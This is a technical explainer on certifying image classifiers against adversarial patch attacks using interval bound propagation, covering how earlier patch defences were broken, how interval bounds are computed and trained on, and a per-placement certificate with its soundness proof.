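# Certified robustness to adversarial patches by interval bound propagation

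## Adversarial patches, certificates and interval arithmetic

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered to make the prediction wrong. Most research on adversarial examples lets the attacker change every pixel by at most a small amount ε. In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker instead picks one small contiguous region, usually a square, fills it with any valid pixel values and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

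Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a way to prove that no alteration from a given set can change a prediction. It replaces each pixel value with a range, then computes lower and upper bounds for every unit in the network, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used these bounds to train networks to withstand small changes to every pixel. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, extended the method to patches, producing the first patch defence that came with a proof.

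Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), where they built a patch that works in any scene. They pasted it onto random photographs at random positions, scales and rotations, and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to raise the expected log-probability of a chosen class. Then they printed it on a standard colour printer. The classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed the sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A patch that must work on every image has to be fairly large. In *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (2018), Hayes reproduced the finding that a patch covering 10% of the image makes the classifier assign the target class to more than 90% of images. A patch tailored to one image can be much smaller. In *LaVAN*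 (2018), Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg fooled the classifier Inception v3 with visible noise on 2% of the pixels, none of them over the main object.

Chiang and colleagues argue that the patch model is a more realistic picture of a physical attack. Someone with a sticker or paint controls part of one object, which fills only part of the camera's view. Changing every pixel slightly would require control of the whole scene or the image file. The attacker also has little reason to make the patch subtle. Brown and colleagues point out that many systems run with nobody checking the inputs, and that people who notice a patch may take it for art. It therefore makes sense to limit the patch's area but not how much each pixel inside it can change.

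The model is still a simplification, mostly in the attacker's favour. It assumes the attacker controls each pixel in the patch exactly, which is not possible with a printed sticker. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches designed to hide people from object detectors, systems that locate objects in an image. The detectors' average precision under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to nine metres. Overestimating the attacker in this way is the safer error for a guarantee. However, a proof for one patch of a given size does not cover a larger patch or a second one.

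### How the early defences broke

The first defences against patches tried to find the patch and neutralise it before the image reached the classifier. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing* (LGS), observed that pixel values change abruptly inside a patch. LGS measures how steeply the values change at each pixel and scales the result to a number g between 0 and 1. It sets g to zero in 15×15 blocks where the average g is 0.1 or less, then multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, where λ sets the strength. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, patches of 42×42 pixels (about 2% of the image) cut the accuracy of Inception v3 from 75.6% to 11.0%. With LGS, accuracy under the same attack was 70.9%.

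Hayes's Digital Watermarking (DW) defence computes a saliency map of the pixels that most influence the prediction and blanks out any unnaturally dense cluster. It restored the right class for 63% of successful 2% patches when the attacker wanted any wrong class, and for over 90% when the attacker aimed at a particular one. It also caused the classifier to mislabel 12% of clean images.

Both papers also tried attacks that took the defence into account, but neither found the important one. Hayes got past DW by scattering the same 2% of pixels over the whole image, which cut the recovery rate from 98.0% to 4.6%, but the scattered pixels no longer formed a patch. Naseer and colleagues used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which attacks through a processing step that has no useful gradient. It runs the step normally going forward and treats it as the identity when computing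 gradients. BPDA succeeded on only 18% of images with LGS, against 88% with no defence.

Chiang and colleagues then broke both defences with ordinary patches and with patches confined to the corners of the image. Their attack takes repeated small steps along the sign of the loss gradient. BPDA was enough against DW, but against LGS they differentiated through the smoothing itself. Although the choice of blocks has no usable gradient, the multiplication by 1 − λg does, and BPDA discards it.

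| Defence | Attack accounts for the defence | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | no | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| DW | no | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| DW | yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The table gives the accuracy of the defended ImageNet classifiers in their tests. The accuracies in the "no" rows are close to those reported in the original papers, so poor reimplementation of the defences does not explain the collapse.

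This was a familiar pattern. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the paper that introduced BPDA, examined nine defences without proofs from one machine-learning conference and found that seven appeared strong because attackers could not easily follow their gradients. The pattern persisted in 2025, when Zheng and colleagues tested 11 patch defences on object detectors, including LGS. Against attacks aimed only at the detector, LGS raised the average precision for people from 30.7% to 71.6%, but attacks that accounted for the defences still substantially bypassed them.

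### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

The aim is to measure true robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly whatever patch the attacker uses. An attack tries only some of the possible patches. If one works, the image is not robust, but if none works, the image is counted as robust even though an untried patch might succeed. Accuracy under attack, or empirical robust accuracy, is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The 78% and the 14% for LGS were both correct upper bounds, but the second could not have been predicted from the first.

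Certified accuracy counts an image only when a proof covers every patch in the set. A proof can fail because the image is vulnerable or because the proof method is too crude, so certified accuracy can underestimate the true accuracy under attack. It is still a lower bound, because no patch in the set can change the classification of a certified image.

Gowal and colleagues give an example of a strong attack failing to find an error that exists, in the setting where every pixel may change slightly. A network trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, classified an "eight" correctly after 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD, the standard iterative attack) from each of 10 random starts. Exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a "two". Their results also show how an attack and a proof together bound robust accuracy, the attack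 from above and the proof from below. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, on pixel values between 0 and 1, PGD produced errors on 2.11% of test images and a proof covered all but 2.23%, so the true robust accuracy is between 97.77% and 97.89%. For a network trained against attacks on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64×64, PGD produced errors on 70.03% and there was no useful proof, so the true robust accuracy could be anything up to about 30%.

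Exact answers would close the gap, but computing them is NP-hard, as *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) and many other papers note. Exact solvers exist but are far too slow to run at every training step. The practical alternative is a bound that is quick to compute and always valid, though possibly loose.

### Carrying intervals through a network

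IBP starts from a box, a set in which each pixel ranges over its own interval. For small changes to every pixel, each interval is the pixel's value plus or minus ε. For a patch at one known position, the pixels inside it get the full range [0, 1] and every other pixel keeps a single value. (Covering all positions takes more work, because the set of images is then no longer a box.)

Take a linear layer, which computes Wx + b from its input x with a matrix of weights W and a vector b. Convolutions have the same form. Write each input interval as a centre c and a radius r, half its width, so that an input xⱼ equals cⱼ + dⱼ with dⱼ anywhere between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Output i is then

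(Wc + b)ᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼdⱼ.

The first part is fixed. The sum is largest when each dⱼ sits at the end of its range that matches the sign of Wᵢⱼ, and every term then contributes |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. It is smallest at the opposite ends. The new centre and radius are therefore

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive.

An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), is even simpler to handle. The endpoints of the input interval give the endpoints of the output interval, so [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. Alternating the two rules takes the box through the whole network with about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes.

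At the end, each class has a score interval. The margin against class y is the true class's score minus the score of y, and it can never be lower than

(lower bound of the true class) − (upper bound of class y).

If this number is positive for every wrong class y, no image in the box changes the prediction, and the image has its certificate.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units illustrates the calculation. Let x₁ be a pixel inside the patch, with range [0, 1], and x₂ a pixel outside it, with value 0.4. The first hidden unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. Its centre is 1.1 and its radius is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 1, so its interval is [0.1, 2.1], which ReLU leaves unchanged. The second computes −x₁ + x₂, with centre −0.1 and radius 0.5, so its interval is [−0.6, 0.4], which ReLU changes to [0, 0.4]. Suppose the true class's score is 0.5 plus the first unit's output, and the only other class's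 score is the second unit's output. The true class scores at least 0.6 and the other at most 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.2 and no value of the patch pixel can change the prediction.

### Training on the bounds

On an ordinary network these bounds are usually too wide to prove anything, so IBP is mainly a training method. Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is log(1 + Σ exp(−margin)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes. IBP training replaces each margin with its lower bound. This is usually written as the cross-entropy function applied to the negated lower bounds, as if they were scores.

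Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that the loss on the bounds is an upper bound on the loss for the worst image in the box. This holds because the loss falls as any margin rises, and no image in the box has a margin below its bound. Training on the bounds therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that adversarial training, which uses the images an attack finds, minimises a lower bound on this loss. It tends to produce networks that resist known attacks but are hard to certify.

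Plain gradient descent on the IBP loss is unstable, and Zhang and colleagues report that it often diverges. Gowal and colleagues settled on three remedies.

One way to tighten the bounds is to merge the last linear layer with the subtraction of scores. Suppose a hidden unit h ranges over [0, 1], the true class's score is h + 0.1 and the other class's score is h. Bounding the scores separately gives a margin of at least 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. Subtracting first gives the exact margin, (h + 0.1) − h = 0.1. In the reported tests on real networks, the gain was small but consistent.

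Another technique is to widen the intervals gradually during training. Training starts at ε = 0, where the loss is the ordinary one, and slowly raises ε to its target. Gowal and colleagues found this schedule necessary. Chiang and colleagues do the same with patches. Their input intervals start at zero width and reach the full pixel range after 61 of 100 passes through the training data on MNIST, and after 121 of 200 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes.

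Gowal and colleagues also mixed in the ordinary loss on the unmodified image, with a weight that falls from 1 to ½ during training. Chiang and colleagues dropped this loss because it did not improve their certificates.

IBP's speed makes this approach practical. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds per pass through the data for IBP, compared with 1.5 seconds for standard training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training, and two minutes for another certified method with more elaborate bounds.

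### Why the bounds are loose

Each IBP step is exact for a single unit, but the bounds become loose because IBP treats the units of a layer as independent. Let h₁ and h₂ both equal ReLU(x₁), with x₁ in [0, 1], and let the margin be 0.3 + h₁ − h₂. The two units always cancel, so the margin is 0.3 for every input. IBP keeps only a separate interval [0, 1] for each unit, so it allows h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at once, which no input produces. Its lower bound is therefore 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7, and it cannot certify the prediction even though the prediction is safe. Merging the last layer does not help, because the dependence between h₁ and h₂ is lost in an earlier layer. The training loss computed from this bound is about 1.10, although no input gives a loss above 0.56.

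The earlier example did not have this problem because of its signs. Raising x₁ raised the first unit and lowered the second. The margin adds the first and subtracts the second, so both effects moved it in the same direction, and a single value of x₁ was worst for both. In the cancelling example, the two effects oppose each other. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves a general condition for networks of two linear layers with no activation between them. IBP is exact for every box if and only if, for each pair of input and output, the products of weights along all connecting paths have the same sign. The exact radius after several linear layers comes from the absolute value of the product of their matrices, whereas IBP uses the product of the absolute values, so terms of opposite sign cannot cancel.

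Tightness measures how much IBP over-widens the bounds on a network's outputs. It is the width of the smallest possible box around the outputs divided by the width of the IBP box, so a value of 1 means that IBP is exact. For two linear layers with random initial weights, tightness falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the hidden layer's width, and is about 0.056 at 500 hidden units. It also falls exponentially with depth. This explains why IBP can certify almost nothing about an untrained network, and why training has to start with narrow intervals.

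### Why training tightens them

The looseness of the IBP bound depends on the weights, not only on the function they compute. Suppose the two cancelling units have a common weight t, so that the margin is 0.3 + th₁ − th₂. The network computes the constant 0.3 for every t, but the IBP bound is 0.3 − t. The ordinary loss therefore doesn't depend on t, while the IBP loss falls as t shrinks, and once t is below 0.3 the bound is positive and certifies the prediction. Gradient descent on the IBP loss thus favours removing cancelling paths, and standard training does not. Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks, showing that under certain conditions on the gradients, a small step that reduces the extra loss due to the intervals does not reduce tightness.

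IBP training makes interval bounds much tighter on real networks. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.007 after training against PGD and 0.977 after IBP training of the same architecture. Gowal and colleagues checked their IBP-trained networks with a solver that needs much more computation, and the proved error bounds improved only slightly, from 8.21% to 8.05% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and from 68.44% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The improvement was larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, from 55.88% to 49.98%. The benefit of IBP training is specific to interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues took an IBP-trained MNIST network with a proved error bound of 10.68% at ε = 0.3 and applied CROWN, which normally gives much tighter bounds than intervals do. The best error bound CROWN could prove was 65.26%.

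Training for this tightness reduces accuracy. Mao and colleagues show that exact interval bounds restrict a network's weights. If two linear layers together map d inputs to d outputs with no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix are free, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10. In the CIFAR-10 comparison at 8/255, clean accuracy was 69.3% for the PGD-trained network and 42.2% for the IBP-trained one, which had a certified accuracy of 31.0%. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites a proof that networks certifiable by intervals can in principle approximate any continuous function, as well as later work showing that interval certification has fundamental limits.

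Training on tighter bounds has generally given worse certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues, following an analysis by Jovanović and others, attribute this to tighter relaxations making the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. Researchers have made more progress by relaxing IBP training. SABR, a method from 2023, propagates a smaller box around a point that an attack has found. In tests by Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reached 75.6% clean and 57.7% certified accuracy at a tightness of only 0.182, compared with 63.0% and 51.3% for plain IBP at 0.803. At 8/255 the certified accuracies were almost equal, at 31.2% and 31.0%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared such methods after tuning each with equal care and found that recent advances were much smaller than the original papers had suggested, especially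 at larger ε.

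## The set of all images a patch can produce

A certificate against patches has to cover every content the attacker might choose, at every placement. Chiang and colleagues express both choices with an operator A, where A(x, p, l) is the image x after the attacker has pasted content p at placement l. The constraint set of x is the set of all such images,

B(x) = {A(x, p, l) : p ∈ P and l ∈ L},

where P contains the allowed contents and L the allowed placements. In the standard setting, P contains every n×n square of pixel values between 0 and 1, and L contains every position where the square lies entirely inside the image. In a colour image, the attacker sets all three channels of each pixel under the patch.

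The unmodified image always belongs to B(x), because the attacker may paste the same pixels that were there before. A proof that the classifier is correct on all of B(x) therefore covers the unmodified image too, so certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Brown and colleagues' operator also takes a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of scale, as an argument. The certified set is defined without that argument, so a guarantee covers a rotated patch only if the rotated patch still fits inside the square.

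### The same set in mask notation

Later papers mostly describe the patch with a mask, an array of zeros and ones the size of the image. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) use a mask r that is 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere. A patched image is then r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′, where x′ is any valid image and ⊙ multiplies two arrays pixel by pixel. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021), *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *CertMask* (2025) and *MRCert* (2026) put the ones inside the patch instead. Papers also use the same letters for different things. For example, Chiang and colleagues use p for the content of the patch, while Han and colleagues use it for the mask.

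| Source | Patched image | Mask inside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′ | 0 |
| Han and colleagues | (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x̂ | 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | (J − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ x″, with J all ones | 1 |
| *CertMask* | r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x | 1 |

These formulas describe the same set as B(x). For any image A(x, p, l), let r be the mask for placement l, and let x′ be any image that shows p there. The mask formula keeps x outside the patch and takes p inside it, which gives A(x, p, l). Conversely, given a mask and an image x′, let p be the part of x′ under the patch. The rest of x′ has no effect because the mask multiplies it by zero.

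The formula in *CertMask* allows the patch content z to take any real values. A defence that blanks out the patch does not need to bound these values, but IBP needs a finite interval for every pixel, so the definition here must include the range [0, 1].

### A union of boxes

In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021), the set for a patch whose top-left corner is in row i and column j contains every image with values in [0, 1] that agrees with x outside the patch.

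For a known placement, the set of images a patch can produce is a box. Each pixel inside the patch can take any value in [0, 1] independently of the others, and each pixel outside it keeps its original value. IBP's input intervals therefore represent this set exactly, and any looseness in the bounds comes from propagating the intervals through the network.

When the attacker also chooses the placement, the set becomes a union with one box B_l(x) per placement:

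B(x) = ⋃ B_l(x), over all l in L.

The union of these boxes is not a box. With a small patch, the attacker can turn the top-left pixel white or the bottom-right pixel white, but not both at once. Any box that contains both of those images also contains the image with both pixels white. The boxes overlap, since all of them contain x, and neighbouring placements share most of their pixels.

A margin is positive on the whole union exactly when it is positive on every box, so checking it for all patches reduces to checking a finite number of boxes, a task suited to IBP. Checking the images one by one would be infeasible even for tiny patches. With 256 grey levels, a 2×2 patch at a single placement on an MNIST digit has 256⁴ possible contents, or about 4.3 billion.

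### Counting the placements

In an image m pixels wide, a patch n pixels wide can start in any of the first m − n + 1 columns. The same holds for the rows, so a square patch on a square image has (m − n + 1)² placements.

| Image | Patch | Placements |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 | 2×2 | 27² = 729 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 2×2 | 31² = 961 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 5×5 | 28² = 784 |
| ImageNet, resized to 224×224 | 32×32 | 193² = 37,249 |

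A larger patch has fewer possible placements, and therefore fewer boxes, but each box leaves more pixels free. On CIFAR-10, going from a 2×2 patch to a 5×5 patch removes 177 boxes and raises the number of free pixels in each from 4 to 25. For a patch of fixed size, the number of boxes grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels in the image.

Some published placement counts are approximate. Chiang and colleagues report "over a thousand" placements on CIFAR-10, which is closer to the image's 1,024 pixels than to the exact counts. Xiang and colleagues give 40,000 for a 24×24 mask on a 224×224 image, where the formula gives 40,401. Fischer and colleagues give the exact count of 729 for MNIST.

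Other counts differ because they cover a different set of images. In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) divide the image into fixed, non-overlapping square groups. A 28×28 image has 196 groups of 2×2 pixels, so 533 of the 729 possible placements of a 2×2 patch straddle a group boundary. They acknowledge that a fixed partition may fail to capture arbitrary patch shapes in the physical world.

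The list L can also be deliberately short. Chiang and colleagues allowed only the four corner placements when they attacked earlier defences, but every placement when they evaluated their own certified networks. Both choices made the task harder. An attacker who can place the patch anywhere can still use an attack that works from the corners. But a proof that covers only the corners could be almost worthless. A classifier that ignores the outer five rows and columns on every side of the image is immune to all 5×5 corner patches, yet a patch in the middle may fool it as easily as before.

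Allowing more placements enlarges the constraint set, so it can lower the true robust accuracy of a fixed network but never raise it. Two certified accuracies are comparable only if they are computed for the same placements and patch size. Restricting the placements can still be reasonable when the scene justifies it. For example, Nakagawa and colleagues point out that nobody can attach a sticker to the sky.

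### Why a single box around the set fails

When the patch can go anywhere, the smallest box containing B(x) is the set of all valid images, so running IBP once on that box does not give a useful certificate.

The smallest box containing every patched image is the full cube [0, 1]ᵈ, where d is the number of input values. Every pixel lies under the patch in at least one placement, where the attacker can set each of its colour channels to 0 or 1. The interval for each channel must therefore contain all of [0, 1], and it need not extend further because every patched image has valid pixel values.

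The cube does not depend on the original image x. A proof over it would show that the network assigns the same class to every possible image. The single box therefore cannot certify any image for a classifier that predicts more than one class, however robust the network or precise the verification method. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, make the same observation for attackers who may change any t pixels of an image. When t = 1, these attackers can produce the same set of images as a 1×1 patch.

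If the attacker can place a patch only in the corners, the enclosing box is smaller but still includes images that no single patch can produce. For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, the box lets all 100 pixels in the four corners vary at once, although one patch covers only 25.

A row of four pixels shows how much the single box overstates the attack. Let x = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2), let the patch be one pixel wide, and let the margin be x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄. Without a patch, the margin is 1.4. Depending on which pixel the patch covers, the attacker lowers the margin most by setting x₁ or x₂ to 0, or x₃ or x₄ to 1.

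| Pixel under the patch | Worst value | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.5 |
| x₄ | 1 | 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.6 |

The smallest margin is 0.5, which is positive, so no one-pixel patch can change the prediction. The single box also contains the image (0, 0, 1, 1), whose margin is −2. The four possible reductions in the margin are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and the bound over the box subtracts all four even though the attacker can cause only one.

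### The convex hull

The convex hull of B(x) encloses it more tightly than a box does. It is the smallest convex set that contains B(x), and it consists of all weighted averages of patched images. In the four-pixel example, averaging (0, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.8, 1, 0.2) gives (0.45, 0.8, 0.55, 0.2). This image is in the hull, but the attacker cannot produce it with one patch because it has half-strength changes at both the first and third pixels.

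Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe the hull exactly. For a one-pixel patch on a greyscale image, each pixel's change is expressed as a fraction of the distance from its original value to the limit, 0 or 1, that it moved towards. An image lies in the hull if and only if these fractions add up to at most 1. In the average above, x₁ and x₃ have each moved by 0.45 out of a possible 0.9, so the sum is exactly 1. For k pixels, the hull fills 1/k! of the cube's volume, which is 1/24 in the example and 1/784! for an MNIST image.

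Replacing B(x) by its hull doesn't change the minimum of a linear function. The function's value at an average of images is the same average of its values at those images. An average can't be lower than its lowest term, so the minimum over the hull in the example is still 0.5.

This argument breaks down once the network contains a nonlinear layer. Consider an image of two black pixels, x = (0, 0), with a one-pixel patch and the margin

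0.4 − x₁ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If the patch changes x₁, the last two terms cancel and the margin is 0.4. If it changes x₂, both terms are zero and the margin is again 0.4. The margin is positive in both cases, so no patch can change the prediction. But the hull also contains (0.5, 0.5), the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the margin is −0.1. Even a perfect analysis of the network over the hull would therefore fail to certify this image, while two analyses, one per placement, would succeed.

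Practical methods also lose precision when they bound the network's ReLUs. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen bound each unit between linear functions of the pixels, then find the exact minimum and maximum of those functions over the hull. The linear bounds on each ReLU must hold for all placements at once, so they have to allow for a wider range of inputs than any one placement produces. The researchers tested the method against an exact solver on the first 100 test images of several datasets, with an attacker who could change any one pixel.

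| Network | Correct on clean images | Robust (exact solver) | Proved with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, trained against PGD | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, trained against PGD | 70 | 61 | 0 |

Most of these images were robust, but on two of the four networks the method could not prove this for any of them. The researchers were able to verify the full set when they used the bounds inside an exact solver that divides the pixels into smaller subsets and handles each separately. Tightening a single enclosure therefore does not replace splitting up the set of placements.

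### What a guarantee for squares covers

The attacker may leave any pixel under the patch unchanged, so an image belongs to B(x) whenever all its altered pixels lie inside one allowed square. As Chiang and colleagues note, a certificate for n×n patches therefore covers every shape that fits inside the square. These shapes include smaller squares, and two small stickers close enough together for one square to contain both. The certificate also covers a patch that hangs over the edge of the image, because the visible part fits inside a square placed against that edge.

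The same rule applies to rotated patches. A square of side s, rotated to any angle, fits inside an upright square of side s√2. A 5×5 guarantee therefore covers a square about 3.5 pixels wide at any rotation, provided that every pixel the square touches, even partly, lies inside the 5×5 region.

The proof still holds when the patch's content is restricted. Brown and colleagues also made disguised patches, whose pixels had to stay close to those of a chosen picture. P already includes every image these patches can produce, as well as those produced by a universal patch, which the attacker designs without seeing the image.

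The guarantee does not cover shapes that extend beyond the square, even if they contain fewer pixels. A line of six pixels is outside the 5×5 constraint set, although the square has 25. The guarantee also does not cover placements missing from L or larger patches. In the four-pixel example, no patch of width 1 could bring the margin below 0.5, but a patch of width 2 can set x₁ and x₂ to 0 and reduce it to −0.3.

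Pixels outside the patch must also keep their exact values, so the constraint set does not include the shadows or exposure changes that a real sticker may cause. In a physical attack, x is the photograph the camera would have taken without the sticker, which the system's operator normally does not have. The certification procedure also needs the true class. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat certified accuracy on labelled test images as an estimate of robustness in deployment, and do not claim a guarantee for individual images there.

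With several separate patches, the constraint set needs one box for each combination of placements. If one patch has N placements, then K patches of the same size have N choose K combinations, counting those in which patches overlap. Two 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10 give 306,936 boxes, compared with 784 for one patch. Two 32×32 patches on a 224×224 image give about 694 million. If each patch is a single pixel, three patches on an MNIST image give about 80 million boxes, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call it infeasible to verify a box for each set of pixels once there are more than two pixels.

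Splitting a patch in two can also make the attack stronger for the same total area. In the four-pixel example, two one-pixel patches can set x₁ to 0 and x₃ to 1, for a margin of −0.4, slightly worse than the −0.3 from one patch of width 2. Xiang and colleagues measured a much larger effect with PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the image. On 500 ImageNet images, its certified accuracy was 63.2% against one square patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% against two square patches covering 1% each. On CIFAR-10, it was 91.2% against one patch and 76.6% against two.

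## Certifying with one set of intervals per placement

The constraint set is a union of boxes, one per placement, and IBP can handle any single box. Chiang and colleagues therefore run IBP once for every placement and keep the worst result. For an image x, their certificate takes four steps:

1. For a placement l, give every pixel under the patch the interval [0, 1]. Give every other pixel an interval of zero width at its original value.
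2. Carry the intervals through the network. This yields m(l, y), a lower bound on the margin against the wrong class y when the patch is at l.
3. Repeat for every placement, and for each wrong class keep the smallest bound, m(y) = min m(l, y) over all l in L.
4. Certify the image if m(y) is non-negative for every wrong class y.

The procedure never searches for a harmful patch. The interval [0, 1] stands for all contents at once, and the loop covers all positions. A CIFAR-10 image with a 5×5 patch needs 784 interval passes. Chiang and colleagues consider this tolerable at test time, and they run the full loop on the test images however they trained the network. (Later work reuses parts of one placement's proof for others.)

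In the earlier four-pixel example, the margin was x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and the single box gave a lower bound of −2. With one box per placement, IBP gives lower bounds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The smallest is positive, so the image is certified. These bounds are exact because the margin is linear in the pixels.

Separating the placements does not remove the looseness that arises inside a network. Suppose the earlier image of two black pixels has the margin 0.4 − x₁ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If the patch covers x₂, the ReLU's input lies in [−1, 0], so its output is 0 and the bound is 0.4. If the patch covers x₁, both x₁ and the ReLU's output range over [0, 1]. IBP does not track that they cancel, so it returns 0.4 − 1 + 0 = −0.6. The image gets no certificate, although its margin is 0.4 under every patch.

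In a convolutional network, a single patch affects only a small part of the first layer. The smaller of the two convolutional networks in these experiments starts with 4×4 windows spaced two pixels apart. On a CIFAR-10 image, a 5×5 patch overlaps at most 16 of the more than 200 window positions, and units at the other positions keep exact values. In a fully connected network, every first-layer unit takes input from the patch. The convolutional units whose windows overlap the patch get very wide intervals. When a window lies entirely under the patch, each of its inputs has a radius of 0.5, about 16 times the radius for changes of 8/255 to every pixel.

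### Proof of soundness

The certificate is sound: if every m(y) is positive, the network assigns the true class to every image in B(x).

To prove this, take any image z in B(x). By the definition of the constraint set, z shows some content p at some placement l, so z lies in the box for l. Now run the network on z and compare each unit's value with the interval that IBP computed for l.

- **Input.** Every pixel of z lies in its interval, because z is in the box.
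- **Later layers.** Suppose a layer's inputs lie in their intervals. The IBP rules for linear and ReLU layers give the exact range of each output over such inputs, so every output lies in its interval too.

By induction, every unit's value lies in its interval. Merging the last layer with the subtraction of scores gives a linear layer whose outputs are the margins, so the margins lie in their intervals too. The margin of z against y is therefore at least m(l, y) ≥ m(y) > 0. This holds for every image z in B(x), so no patch in the set changes the prediction.

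The proof holds for any network because it assumes nothing about the weights. Training only affects how often the bounds are positive. The proof does not rule out a tie between two classes if m(y) is exactly zero, which Chiang and colleagues allow. It also assumes exact arithmetic, but a GPU rounds its results, so a computed bound barely above zero is not strictly a proof.

The argument uses only one property of IBP, that m(l, y) never exceeds the true margin. Any other valid bound could replace it, but would have to be fast to compute because each image needs hundreds of them. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) bounds the margins with a convex relaxation of each ReLU. Its MNIST network took about five hours to train against small changes to every pixel, with one region per image. Naively repeating that work for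 each of the 729 placements of a 2×2 patch would take about five months.

Wong and Kolter also describe how to use certificates when the true class is unknown. They compute the margins for the predicted class instead, and flag any image whose prediction they cannot certify. Their argument concerns small changes to every pixel, but it also applies to patches. Suppose a camera produces an image z, which may be a patched version of some image x. The two images differ only under the patch, so x also belongs to B(z). If the certificate shows that every image in B(z) gets the same class as z, then x gets that class too, and the patch has not changed the prediction.

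Such a detector catches every successful attack within the constraint set, but it raises false alarms on unmodified images that lack a certificate, including every image that the network classifies correctly but cannot certify. With the all-patch networks described below, these correctly classified images make up 11.5% of test images on CIFAR-10 and 31.6% on MNIST for 5×5 patches. Passing the check shows that no patch altered the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong.

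### Taking minima class by class

The minima m(y) can come from different placements. For example, the bound against "cat" may be lowest for a patch in one corner, while the bound against "dog" may be lowest for a patch in the centre. Together, the minima may then describe a threat that no single patch poses.

An image passes if m(l, y) is non-negative for every placement l and wrong class y. Checking only the smallest bound for each class across placements doesn't weaken the certificate, because if that bound is non-negative, so are the bounds at all other placements.

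The training loss does change, because it adds up contributions from all the wrong classes. In all-patch training, Chiang and colleagues minimise

log(1 + Σ exp(−m(y))),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Here is an example with two placements and two wrong classes:

| | Bound against class A | Bound against class B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| Placement 2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
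| Minimum for each class | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.97 |

Each placement alone gives a loss of 0.63, but the all-patch loss is 0.97. In general,

worst loss from any patch ≤ highest loss bound for any one placement ≤ all-patch loss.

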